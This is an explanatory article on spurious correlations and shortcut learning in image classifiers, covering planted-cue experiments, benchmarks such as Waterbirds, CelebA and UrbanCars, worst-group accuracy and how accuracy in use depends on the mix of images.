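# Spurious correlations and the failure of image classifiers in real use

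## What a spurious correlation is and why classifiers learn one

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as bird species, road signs, or healthy and diseased lungs. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled examples. If most of the example photographs of ducks also show water, water helps predict the label "duck", and the network may rely on the water as well as the duck, or instead of it. Researchers call the link between the water and the label a spurious correlation.

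Much of the evidence about such cues comes from experiments in which researchers plant the cue themselves. They draw a coloured line on the images of one class, or paste birds onto chosen backgrounds, then train a classifier and check whether its answers follow the cue, which they often do. This raises the question of whether users should expect a classifier that relies on a planted cue in a laboratory test to fail in real use.

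### Training and testing

Take a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its developers collect photographs, label each one, and split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. During training, the network produces a score for each class on each photograph, and a loss function turns the mismatch between scores and label into a number. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the loss goes down, and repeats this many times. The ordinary way to train, empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n training photographs as small as possible:

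minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a photograph, y_i its label and f_θ(x_i) the network's output. The formula doesn't specify which features of the photograph the network should use, so a rule based on the bird's bill and a rule based on the water are equally good if they produce the same loss.

The developers then measure accuracy on the test photographs. This catches memorization, because a network that had merely stored the training answers would do badly on new pictures, but it does not catch reliance on the background. The split was random, so the test birds appear on the same kinds of background in the same proportions as the training birds. If 95% of the photographs in each class show the matching background, a rule that uses only the background will score about 95% in both training and testing, and the developers will think they have a decent bird classifier.

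In a toy demonstration, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing on images that broke it, because it had learned location rather than shape. The first test could not have revealed this because location, shape and even the number of white pixels were each enough to classify those images correctly.

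Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The bird classifier's test set is in-distribution. A set of photos of ducks in farmyards would be out-of-distribution, and splitting the original data at random never produces such a set.

Another way to expose the problem is to measure accuracy separately for different groups of images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group images by class and by the value of the spurious feature. The bird example has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The background-only rule above has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, since it gets every waterbird on land wrong. The ordinary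 test set therefore contains evidence of the problem, in the few photographs where bird and background don't match. But the average hides this evidence, and developers can find it only if they already suspect the background and have labelled it.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect cause and effect. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it would do social harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and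 the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, and a forecaster could predict tides from it fairly well.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a correlation between the label and an image feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. Relevant features are called core features. When a classifier has to identify a bird, the bird's shape, bill and feet are core features, and the water in the photograph is a spurious one. The water would become a core feature and the bird's features spurious if the task were to identify the habitat, even though the photographs and the correlation would be the same.

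The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, where the birds spend more of their time. Others can come from the way people collect the data. If all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do, the signature predicts the label in that data set and perhaps nowhere else. The first kind probably persists in real use more often than the second. Either can be a natural spurious correlation, which is one that nobody introduced on purpose. A correlation that researchers create deliberately, by inserting a mark or composing the images, is a planted pattern.

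A shortcut is a decision rule, such as "water, therefore waterbird", that a classifier learns from a spurious correlation. Some papers, including *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), call reliance on such correlations the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' involuntary body language.

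### Why training picks up the background

The most obvious reason a classifier learns to use the background is that doing so lowers its average loss. When the background matches the label in 95% of photographs, the few where it misleads add less loss than the others remove. The background helps most where the bird is small, blurred or half hidden.

This explanation is incomplete, because a large network can fit every training photograph, including the exceptions. On Waterbirds, a data set that combines photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds, Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way got nearly every training image right, even in its worst group. In testing, it scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

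How easy a feature is to learn also seems to matter. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training favours a spurious feature when it both correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature. Researchers call the general tendency to favour easier features "simplicity bias".

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each stacked a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks' performance fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images, but stayed the same when they shuffled the photographs instead. The networks had learned to use only the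 digits and ignore the photographs, which were harder to tell apart.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same task and reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs. The earlier result is still a fair description of what the usual training methods did on this data, but it does not show that networks cannot learn both features.

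Saying that classifiers learn "easy" features is circular unless "easy" is defined separately from what they learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) do this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it) and varying the two independently. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the class. When the circle was large enough, a standard image network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even when the square was the better clue. The background in a bird photograph is like the large circle, since it usually fills more of the picture than the bird does.

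Hermann and colleagues' comparison with an optimal classifier is valuable because some use of a correlated feature can be statistically justified, so its use alone does not show that training went wrong. On bird images, they found that networks relied on the background far more than was justified. In pictures where the bird and the background suggested different classes, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks classify the bird more accurately. In their theoretical analysis, networks with a common nonlinear unit were biased towards the more available feature, but purely linear networks were not.

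Simplicity bias is not simply a defect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes a large body of work that credits it with helping networks generalize at all. Whether it helps or hurts depends on which feature happens to be the simple one, and on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

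total cost = complexity of the rule + N × average misfit per image

N is the number of training images. With few images, the first term dominates and the classifier learns a crude rule about water. With more images, that rule's misfit adds up until a more complex rule about birds gives a lower total. More data therefore helps in this case, but it can hurt when the most predictive cue is itself complicated, such as a large bank of watermarks that identify where each picture came from. A small data set then protects the classifier, because the complexity of learning the watermarks still outweighs the improvement in fit, and a larger one removes that protection. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on handwritten digits with planted colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features much as the theory predicted.

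The optimization algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a newer algorithm called Muon on images of digits with a planted pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it was biased toward learning the digit. As the pixel grew brighter, the advantage shifted to Muon, which learns the digit and the pixel at once.

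### Two routes to failure on an easy task

These explanations assume that the core feature is either harder to learn than the spurious one or not informative enough by itself. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers still learn to use the background when neither is true. They studied tasks in which a simple boundary based on the core feature alone classifies every image correctly, and the background is only partly reliable. Ordinary training still failed, in two ways.

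They call the first a geometric skew. A classifier that uses only the bird needs weights large enough to classify every photograph in the training set with some margin, including the hard ones, and these weights grow with the number of photographs. (Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth but did not prove why it occurs; they suspect that larger sets include rarer, harder examples.) A classifier that also uses the background can have smaller weights, because the background is enough for the many photographs where it matches the label, and the weights on the bird only have to be large enough for the few exceptions. Training for long enough tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it tends towards a classifier that uses both.

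For linear classifiers they made this precise. Let r be the size of the bird weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. Code the background as +1 or −1, and require each photograph to clear the decision boundary by at least 1. Then the weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is close to 0 and w rises to about 1 or more. Switching the background then shifts the score by about 2, which is enough to reverse a prediction with a margin of 1. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and w shrinks towards 0.

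The second route, a statistical skew, arises because every photograph has about the same loss at the start of training, so the first adjustments follow the majority. If the background matches the label in a share p of the photographs, the early push on its weight is proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0 when there is no correlation and 0.9 when p is 95%. Later steps correct this slowly, because the losses are small by then and so are the corrections. The background's influence relative to the bird's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the influence left after 1,000 units of training takes until about 1,000,000 units to halve. The classifier therefore still uses the background when training stops, even if it would ignore it after unlimited training.

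To check this route on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a data set in which every image appeared twice, once with a matching planted cue and once with a mismatched one. They then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Copying adds no new images, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on this unbalanced set were still more vulnerable when the cue changed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reported a related pattern, in which spurious features shape a network's outputs much sooner than core features do.

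The mathematics covers only linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect other mechanisms to appear in harder ones. Still, it shows that a classifier may use the background even when the bird is clear.

### Correlation, dependence and failure

Discussions of shortcuts often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim about the data is that waterbirds in this collection mostly appear on water. Anyone can check this by counting photographs, without training a classifier. Another claim is that the classifier's output changes when only the background changes. This is called dependence, and researchers can test for it by swapping backgrounds. The last claim is that the classifier makes errors on the photographs people actually give it, and that these errors are frequent or serious enough to matter for its purpose. This is called deployment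 failure.

A correlation in the training images does not guarantee that a classifier will rely on it, and relying on it does not guarantee failure in use. A classifier trained on many photos of ducks on water can still learn to identify them by the bill. One that depends heavily on water may work for years at a lakeside hide where nearly every waterbird is afloat. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of cue, states that spurious features are not always harmful and that people use context too. It treats a cue as harmful when the cue alone can make the classifier predict the class with no bird in the picture.

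Papers define these terms differently, which makes it easy to confuse a correlation with a classifier's dependence on it, or that dependence with failure. *Spawrious* calls a feature spurious only if the classifier already uses it. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. By that definition, a classifier that has learned a shortcut must fail under some conditions, but not necessarily those in which people use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* requires only that the model base its decision on the spurious correlation, whether or not it fails as a result.

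A laboratory test with a planted cue provides evidence of whether a classifier depends on that cue. Whether the classifier fails in real use also depends on the photographs it later receives, and the test provides no information about those.

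## What experiments with planted patterns show

An experiment with a planted pattern starts with ordinary labelled images, such as handwritten digits. The researchers add a mark, for example a bright square in the top-left corner, to a set share of the zeros and to no other digit, then train a network in the usual way. They can then test whether the network still recognizes new zeros without the square, and whether it calls sevens zeros when the square is added to them.

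Researchers plant a mark to measure what a network learns. Attackers use much the same procedure to build a "backdoor" into a network, so that they can later use the mark to trigger a wrong answer.

### Why planting a cue identifies cause and effect

Suppose a bird classifier makes more mistakes on ducks in farmyards than on ducks on ponds. The background may be the cause, but so may other differences between the photographs. A swimming duck's feet are hidden, while a duck in a farmyard may be closer to the camera, partly behind a fence, or of a domestic breed that is rare in the training set. Because these differences occur together, comparing the two sets of photographs cannot show which of them causes the mistakes.

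Planting a square lets researchers test directly whether the network depends on it. They can give the network the same image of a seven twice, once with the square and once without. Nothing else has changed, so the square must have caused any difference in the output.

A second comparison shows where the dependence came from. The researchers train one network on a set with marked zeros and another on the same set without the marks. If they chose the zeros to mark at random, those zeros should not differ systematically from the rest in any other way. They need the second network because a network may react to a mark it never saw in training. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that some strong marks lowered accuracy even when no training image had carried them. Only the further drop in the network trained with the marks comes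 from the planted correlation.

### How few marked images are enough

Most studies of this kind put the cue on a large share of the images in a class. Yang and colleagues tested how rare it could be before networks stopped learning it. They used three standard sets of very small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each and the third has 50,000. In each set they added the cue to images of one class, then repeated the experiment with a second class.

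The experiments used seven marks. Three were small patterns of increasing strength, and three were fixed fields of random noise across the whole image, with pixel values up to a quarter, a half or all of the maximum. The seventh, designed for the digit images, resembled a handwritten 1. Adding it to images of 0 tested whether a network would learn a cue that looked like the core feature of another class. The number of marked images ranged from 0 to 5,000, or from 0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

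To measure the effect, they recorded the probability that a trained network gave to the marked class, with and without the mark on the test image. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images x for which

p(marked class | x with the mark) − p(marked class | x without it) > 1/10

The threshold is one tenth because each set has ten classes. A score of 0.6 would mean that the mark raised the probability by more than ten percentage points on 60% of the test images.

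For the strongest noise pattern, marking three images, about 0.005% of the training set, raised the score significantly compared with marking none, in all three datasets and for both classes. Networks also learned the mark that looked like the digit one. On CIFAR-10 they learned marks even though training randomly shifted and flipped the images, which moved the marks. Natural contexts such as autumn scenery gave a similar but less consistent result.

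It seems odd that three images should matter, since they contribute almost nothing to the average loss. The paper offers a partial explanation with a linear model of two classes, in which a share γ of one class carries the mark. Giving weight to the mark's pixels helps on the marked images. The cost is that random variation in those pixels now disturbs the score of every other image. If the pixels hardly vary elsewhere, the cost is tiny, and the model starts to use the mark almost as soon as any image carries it. Let s be the size of the mark and σ² the variance of the pixels that hold it. Dependence then rises steeply until the marked share reaches roughly

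γ ≈ σ² / s²

If s² is 500 times σ², this is about 0.2% of the class. The calculation suggests that larger marks should need fewer examples, though Yang and colleagues do not claim that it carries over to neural networks.

In their experiments, larger marks did have more effect. They defined a mark's size as the average distance, over all pixels, between an image with the mark and the same image without it. On CIFAR-10, this ranged from 0.84 for the faintest small pattern to 23.20 for the strongest noise. The correlation between a mark's size and its average spurious score was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on MNIST and 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST. But each correlation is based on only seven marks, and the largest marks were also spread over the whole image, so the effects of size and spread are hard to separate.

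The "one to three images" result therefore came from a very conspicuous mark. With the strongest of the small patterns and fewer than 100 marked images, the only networks that learned the correlation were multilayer perceptrons, a simple type that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, needed somewhat more marked images. The larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not learn the small pattern. This is an important limit because convolutional networks are used much more often for photographs. The number of weights doesn't explain the difference, since a convolutional network with 134 million weights was slightly less affected than one with 270,000.

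The experiment also shows that a network can respond to a cue without changing its answer. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The researchers then added the mark to every test image outside the marked class. Accuracy began to fall below the baseline at around 10 to 100 marked training images, or about 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. With the strongest noise, three marked training images were enough to shift the network's probabilities. For some marks, accuracy did not fall even with a fairly large number of marked training images, but the network's outputs still made it easier to tell which marked images had been in the training set.

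### How often the cue matches, and when networks give it up

Besides varying how rare a planted cue is, experimenters can put a cue on every image and vary how often it matches the class. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own border colour. Each training image received its own class's colour with a set probability and one of the nine other colours otherwise. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, then tested it on images with no border and on plain grey images with a coloured border.

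| Training images with the matching colour | Accuracy without borders | Reliance on the border (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

At a perfect match, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes, because training never penalized it for not using the picture. All four networks were trained only on images with borders, so a picture without one was equally unfamiliar to each. The differences between the rows therefore come from the match rate.

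The first row shows that a network can learn a shortcut and still learn to recognize the objects. Even a 50% match makes the border a strong cue, since each wrong colour appears on fewer than 6% of a class's images. The network responded to the border but still recognized more than three quarters of the objects without it. As the match rose from 80% to 95%, the reliance score stayed the same while accuracy without borders fell by 16 points. A reliance score alone therefore does not show how accurate a classifier would be without the cue.

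The paper's main subject is when, during training, a network abandons a shortcut. Its explanation relies on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Truong and Truong propose that a rule based on the border needs larger weights than one based on the object, so that steady shrinking eventually pushes the network from the first to the second. If the squared size of the weights shrinks by a fixed proportion per step, the time this takes is proportional to

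(1 / ηλ) · log(V_shortcut / V_core)

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each V is the sum of the squared weights under the corresponding rule. Doubling the weight decay should halve the time the network takes to drop the shortcut. With too little weight decay, the network would keep the shortcut until training ended, and with too much, it would learn hardly anything.

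The evidence for this theory is weak. The paper reports that waiting times on the border images did not follow the formula. It also states that the small network did best with intermediate weight decay, but its figures show 55% to 58% accuracy without borders at intermediate settings and 58% to 69% at weak ones. A larger network did do best at an intermediate setting, reaching 78.1%. No setting helped the worst group on Waterbirds. The theory's starting assumption is also doubtful. Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers found the reverse, that using the background allows smaller weights, and one passage of the paper itself assigns the shortcut smaller weights. The figures in the table are measurements and do not depend on the theory.

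### Benchmarks from coloured digits to real faces

Most studies of shortcuts use the same few standard data sets, which differ in how much of the images and the correlation the researchers created themselves.

Colored MNIST is the most artificial of these experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for the task of telling digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They gave a random quarter of the images the wrong label, then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but only 10% of the test set. A network that judged perfectly by shape would score 75%, so colour is the better clue in training. A network that uses colour has learned the more reliable feature in its training data, and it fails because the researchers reversed the correlation in the test set. The dataset is useful for testing methods, but it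 provides little evidence about cases in which the core feature is the more reliable one.

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) drew a black dot at the centre of some chest X-rays of people with and without pneumonia. The dot covers about 0.1% of the image. It appears on 5,413 of the 6,939 X-rays with pneumonia (78%) and 883 of the 8,851 without it (10%). However, the paper's text gives 90% for the X-rays with pneumonia.

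Their test of dependence did not consist of removing the dot by hand. They trained an image generator to alter each X-ray as little as possible while changing the classifier's answer, and used a separate detector to check whether the alteration affected the dot. Their score is the change in the detector's output:

score = |d(original) − d(altered)|

With ordinary training it averaged 0.80. To turn a "sick" answer into a "healthy" one, the generator tended to change the dot and leave the lungs much the same. The method reveals an easy way to change the classifier's answer, but the classifier may also respond to signs of disease. The result also fits with Yang and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks did not pick up a tiny cue when fewer than 100 images carried it, because such a cue can still dominate when thousands of images carry it.

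Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another, so only the combination of bird and background is artificial. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of each class, and the network has few images from which to learn what a waterbird looks like on land.

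That group is also at a disadvantage because the training set contains more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so guessing "landbird" in unclear cases raises a network's average accuracy. *Spawrious* cites earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds. Low worst-group accuracy on this benchmark is therefore partly due to unequal class sizes. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the network. Sagawa and colleagues' network got 60.0% with ordinary training, but Truong and Truong's small network, which started from random weights, got between 7% and 9%.

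Waterbirds and the X-rays each contain one planted cue, but real images contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. Each image has a car in the centre, a scene behind it (such as an alley or a field road) and an object to its right (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. Each cue matches the car in 95% of training images, independently of the other. Both cues therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only the scene in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%.

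A network with ordinary training scored 97.6% on images in these proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the scene mismatched, by 11.2 points when only the object did, and by 69.2 points when both did. The last drop is much larger than the other two combined (26.5 points), and it leaves accuracy at 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When one cue still matches, the network gets most answers right, which hides how much it depends on the other. Someone who checks a classifier for one cue at a time could easily conclude that each is a minor problem.

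Li and colleagues also tracked the two cues during training, on images in which neither correlated with the car. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers agreed with the scene 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%, so the network relied less on the scene and more on the object than before. A theory of when networks abandon a shortcut cannot account for this shift if it assumes there is only one shortcut.

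Spawrious looks more natural than these collages, although all of its pictures are synthetic. Its developers used a text-to-image model to generate about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, and a captioning model to discard those that didn't show a dog. In half of the tasks, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining images use a background that all the breeds share. In the test, each breed appears on a background it never had in training, nearly always one that was usual for another breed. A standard network with ordinary training scored 71% to 77% on these tests, compared with 98% to 99% on images like those in its training set.

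In the other tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share two more, and the test swaps the pairs. Accuracy on these tasks ranged from 53% to 84%. The errors suggest that the background was the cause. In one task, the network often labelled dachshunds on snow as Labradors, the breed it had mostly seen on snow.

### CelebA, a middle case

CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair colour and smiling, contains a correlation that nobody planted. Fair hair is much more common among the women than among the men. Of about 163,000 training images, 1,387 show blond men, less than 1%. Networks that learn to detect blond hair from these images come to associate men with dark hair.

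The correlation in CelebA is natural, but Sagawa and colleagues chose the task, taking hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious feature from a long list of labelled attributes. The result depends on that choice. When Truong and Truong trained networks on the same photographs to recognize smiles, with blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was between 87% and 89% and average accuracy between 90% and 91%. CelebA shows that an imbalance as severe as a planted one can arise naturally. It does not show how often such an imbalance affects a task that somebody needs a classifier to do, because researchers could search the attributes for a pair that made a good test.

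### What the researchers decide in advance

Experiments with planted patterns show that ordinary training can make a network depend on a cue that has nothing to do with the class. This dependence tends to grow as the cue matches the class more often and becomes easier to see, though the type of network makes a large difference. Anyone who finds a similar cue in a training set has good reason to test whether the network depends on it.

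These experiments don't show how common such dependence is among classifiers in general, because researchers build the data sets to produce it. *Spawrious* openly reports trying random combinations of breeds and backgrounds and sorting them into easy, medium and hard by how well ordinary training performed. It offers no theory of why some were harder. A data set on which ordinary training did well would be of little use as a benchmark. The planted cues are also unusually simple. A black dot is either present or absent and doesn't affect how the lungs look, whereas real water varies in amount, changes the duck's posture and hides its feet.

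The researchers also decide how often the cue misleads in the test, and this largely determines the error rate. The UrbanCars network had 97.6% accuracy on images in the training proportions. The reported figures imply that the same network would have about 74% accuracy if all four combinations of matching and mismatching cues were equally common, and 28.4% if neither cue ever matched. Estimating its accuracy in a real car park would therefore require knowing how often each combination occurs there.

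## When dependence on a cue turns into errors

A bird classifier's dependence on the background causes failures in deployment only if three other conditions hold. The effect must be strong enough to turn right answers into wrong ones, since a drop from 99% to 80% confidence leaves the answer unchanged. Photographs with misleading backgrounds must occur in use. The resulting errors must also be frequent or serious enough to matter to somebody.

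### Accuracy depends on the mix of images

Split the images into groups by class and background. Then

accuracy in use = Σ over groups (share of the group in use × accuracy on the group)

A benchmark can measure a classifier's accuracy on each group, but each group's share of the images in real use depends on where the classifier is deployed. The table applies the formula to one classifier and three mixes of groups. The accuracies are invented, and the shares in the training mix are those of the Waterbirds training set.

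| Group | Accuracy (invented) | Training mix | Equal groups | Link reversed within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 73.0% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.8% | 25% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 1.2% | 25% | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 22.0% | 25% | 1.2% |
| **All images** | | **97.0%** | **84.8%** | **77.6%** |

The classifier is the same in every column. A developer who reports 97.0% and a critic who reports 77.6% could both have measured correctly.

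The sum becomes simpler if landbirds and waterbirds keep their training proportions and the same share m of each class appears on the mismatched background:

accuracy ≈ 98.1% − m × 21.6 percentage points

In the training set, m, the share of birds on the "wrong" background, is 5%. A user who needs 95% accuracy could accept an m of up to about 14%, nearly three times as high. A user whose birds are mostly on the "wrong" background could not use this classifier.

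Even benchmark averages depend on the mix of groups in the test set. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on a mitigation method, lists the number of images in each Waterbirds group. In the test set, unlike the training set, half the images of each class appear on each background. The invented classifier would score 87.4% on this test set. An "average accuracy on Waterbirds" therefore means little unless the mix is given with it.

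The formula also works only if the benchmark's accuracies hold in real use. The waterbirds on land in this benchmark are cut-outs pasted onto scenery, and a real goose on a lawn may be easier or harder to recognize. If so, the formula would give the wrong total even with the right shares.

### Why a good average can hide a bad group

A group that makes up 1% of the images can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier gets every image in it wrong.

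Blond men are a small group in CelebA, with 180 of the 19,962 test images. Luo and colleagues report that an ordinary network for detecting blond hair had an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%. The worst group must be the blond men, because a 55.4% error rate in any other group would mean more errors than the network made on the whole test set. The network therefore misclassified about 100 of the 180 images, and correcting all of them would raise its average accuracy only to 96.0%.

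Accuracy on such a group is harder to measure with a small test set. A random sample of 1,000 images in the Waterbirds training proportions would contain about 12 waterbirds on land. If the true accuracy on them were 65%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 14 percentage points, so an estimate of 50% or 80% would be unsurprising. The benchmark's test set has 642 of these images, which reduces the standard error to about two points.

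Whether the errors matter depends on what the classifier is for. Suppose a rescue charity uses the bird classifier to find seabirds that have washed ashore after an oil spill. Waterbirds on land are exactly the birds it is looking for, and with 65% accuracy it would miss about a third of them. To take this into account, the charity would have to weight the errors:

expected cost = Σ over groups (share in use × error rate × cost of an error)

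No test of the classifier can supply the costs.

### How strong and how common natural cues are

Benchmarks usually put a strong cue on every image. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether this is also true of data not designed as benchmarks, and proposed two measures for comparing the two kinds of data.

Bias magnitude describes how strongly one feature, such as a water background, shifts the odds of the classes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

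magnitude of feature a = KL(P(y), P(y|a)) = Σ over classes y of P(y) · ln[ P(y) / P(y|a) ]

Here P(y) is the share of class y in the whole data set, and P(y|a) is its share among images with feature a. The magnitude is zero when the two shares are equal for every class.

Take two equally common classes. If 95% of the images with water show waterbirds, the magnitude of water is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83

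If only 60% of them show waterbirds, it is about 0.02.

The comparison with P(y) is necessary because a feature can appear mostly with one class just because that class is common. About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds. An irrelevant feature, such as a particular brand of camera, would have a magnitude close to zero because about 77% of the images with that feature would also show landbirds.

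Bias prevalence is the share of images that carry a feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold:

prevalence = Σ P(a) over all features a with magnitude above the threshold

Kuang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1. With two equally common classes, a feature passes it when about 71% of the images that carry it belong to one class. At this threshold, prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks, since every image had a strongly predictive background or colour. It was 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs. It was 0.15 for the link between race and risk level in COMPAS, which holds a commercial program's ratings of convicted criminals' risk of reoffending.

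If these figures are typical, benchmarks exaggerate the problem, because most images in a natural data set carry no strong cue and a classifier can learn the core feature from them.

### Why benchmarks have high prevalence

Kuang and colleagues also argue mathematically that high prevalence requires unusual data. Their argument covers tasks with two classes and a cue with two values, such as water and land.

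The argument starts with a simpler measure of magnitude. Let ρ(water) be the number of percentage points by which the share of waterbirds is higher in photographs with water than overall, and define ρ(land) in the same way for landbirds on land. If s is the share of photographs with water, then

ρ(land) = s / (1 − s) × ρ(water)

Suppose that half of the birds are waterbirds and that water appears in only 10% of the photographs, always with a waterbird. Seeing water raises the probability of a waterbird from 50% to 100%, so ρ(water) is 50 points. Seeing land raises the probability of a landbird only from 50% to 55.6%, because most waterbirds are also on land, so ρ(land) is 5.6 points. Both backgrounds can be near-perfect cues only if water is about as common as waterbirds. This is their first proposition, that high prevalence requires "matched marginals".

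The requirement is strict only for very strong cues. Their threshold here is a fraction of the largest possible shift. With equally common classes, a threshold of 0.9 means water must appear in 47% to 53% of the photographs. At a threshold of 0.1, the inequalities allow anything from 9% to 91%.

The second proposition is that matching is not enough if one class is rare. The table below shows this when water is exactly as common as waterbirds and the correlation is fixed at 90% of its maximum strength.

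| Share of waterbirds, and of water | Magnitude of water | Magnitude of land | Prevalence at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As waterbirds become rarer, water becomes a stronger cue but land becomes a weaker one, because nearly every bird is a landbird whatever the background. At this strength of correlation, land drops below the threshold when waterbirds make up about 7% of the total, and then only the few photographs with water still count towards prevalence.

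The algebra is sound, but it shows low prevalence only for data with very unequal shares, and how often natural data are like that has to be measured. Prevalence can be high when the shares are moderately unequal. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 26% of the backgrounds are water, and prevalence is still 1.

### How far the measurements reach

The measurements come from very few data sets. Of the two low figures, only the one for COCO comes from images, since COMPAS is a table of records. Kuang and colleagues also plot two more tables, on income and credit, whose distributions look unlike those of the benchmarks. But their plot of CelebA, with heavy make-up as the class and gender as the cue, looks like that of a benchmark.

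Prevalence also depends on which pair of attributes the researcher picks. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with gender, although nobody added the correlation deliberately. The group counts that Luo and colleagues list give magnitudes of 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. Only the magnitude for men passes the threshold of 0.1, and men make up 42% of the training images, so prevalence is 0.42, five times the figure for COCO.

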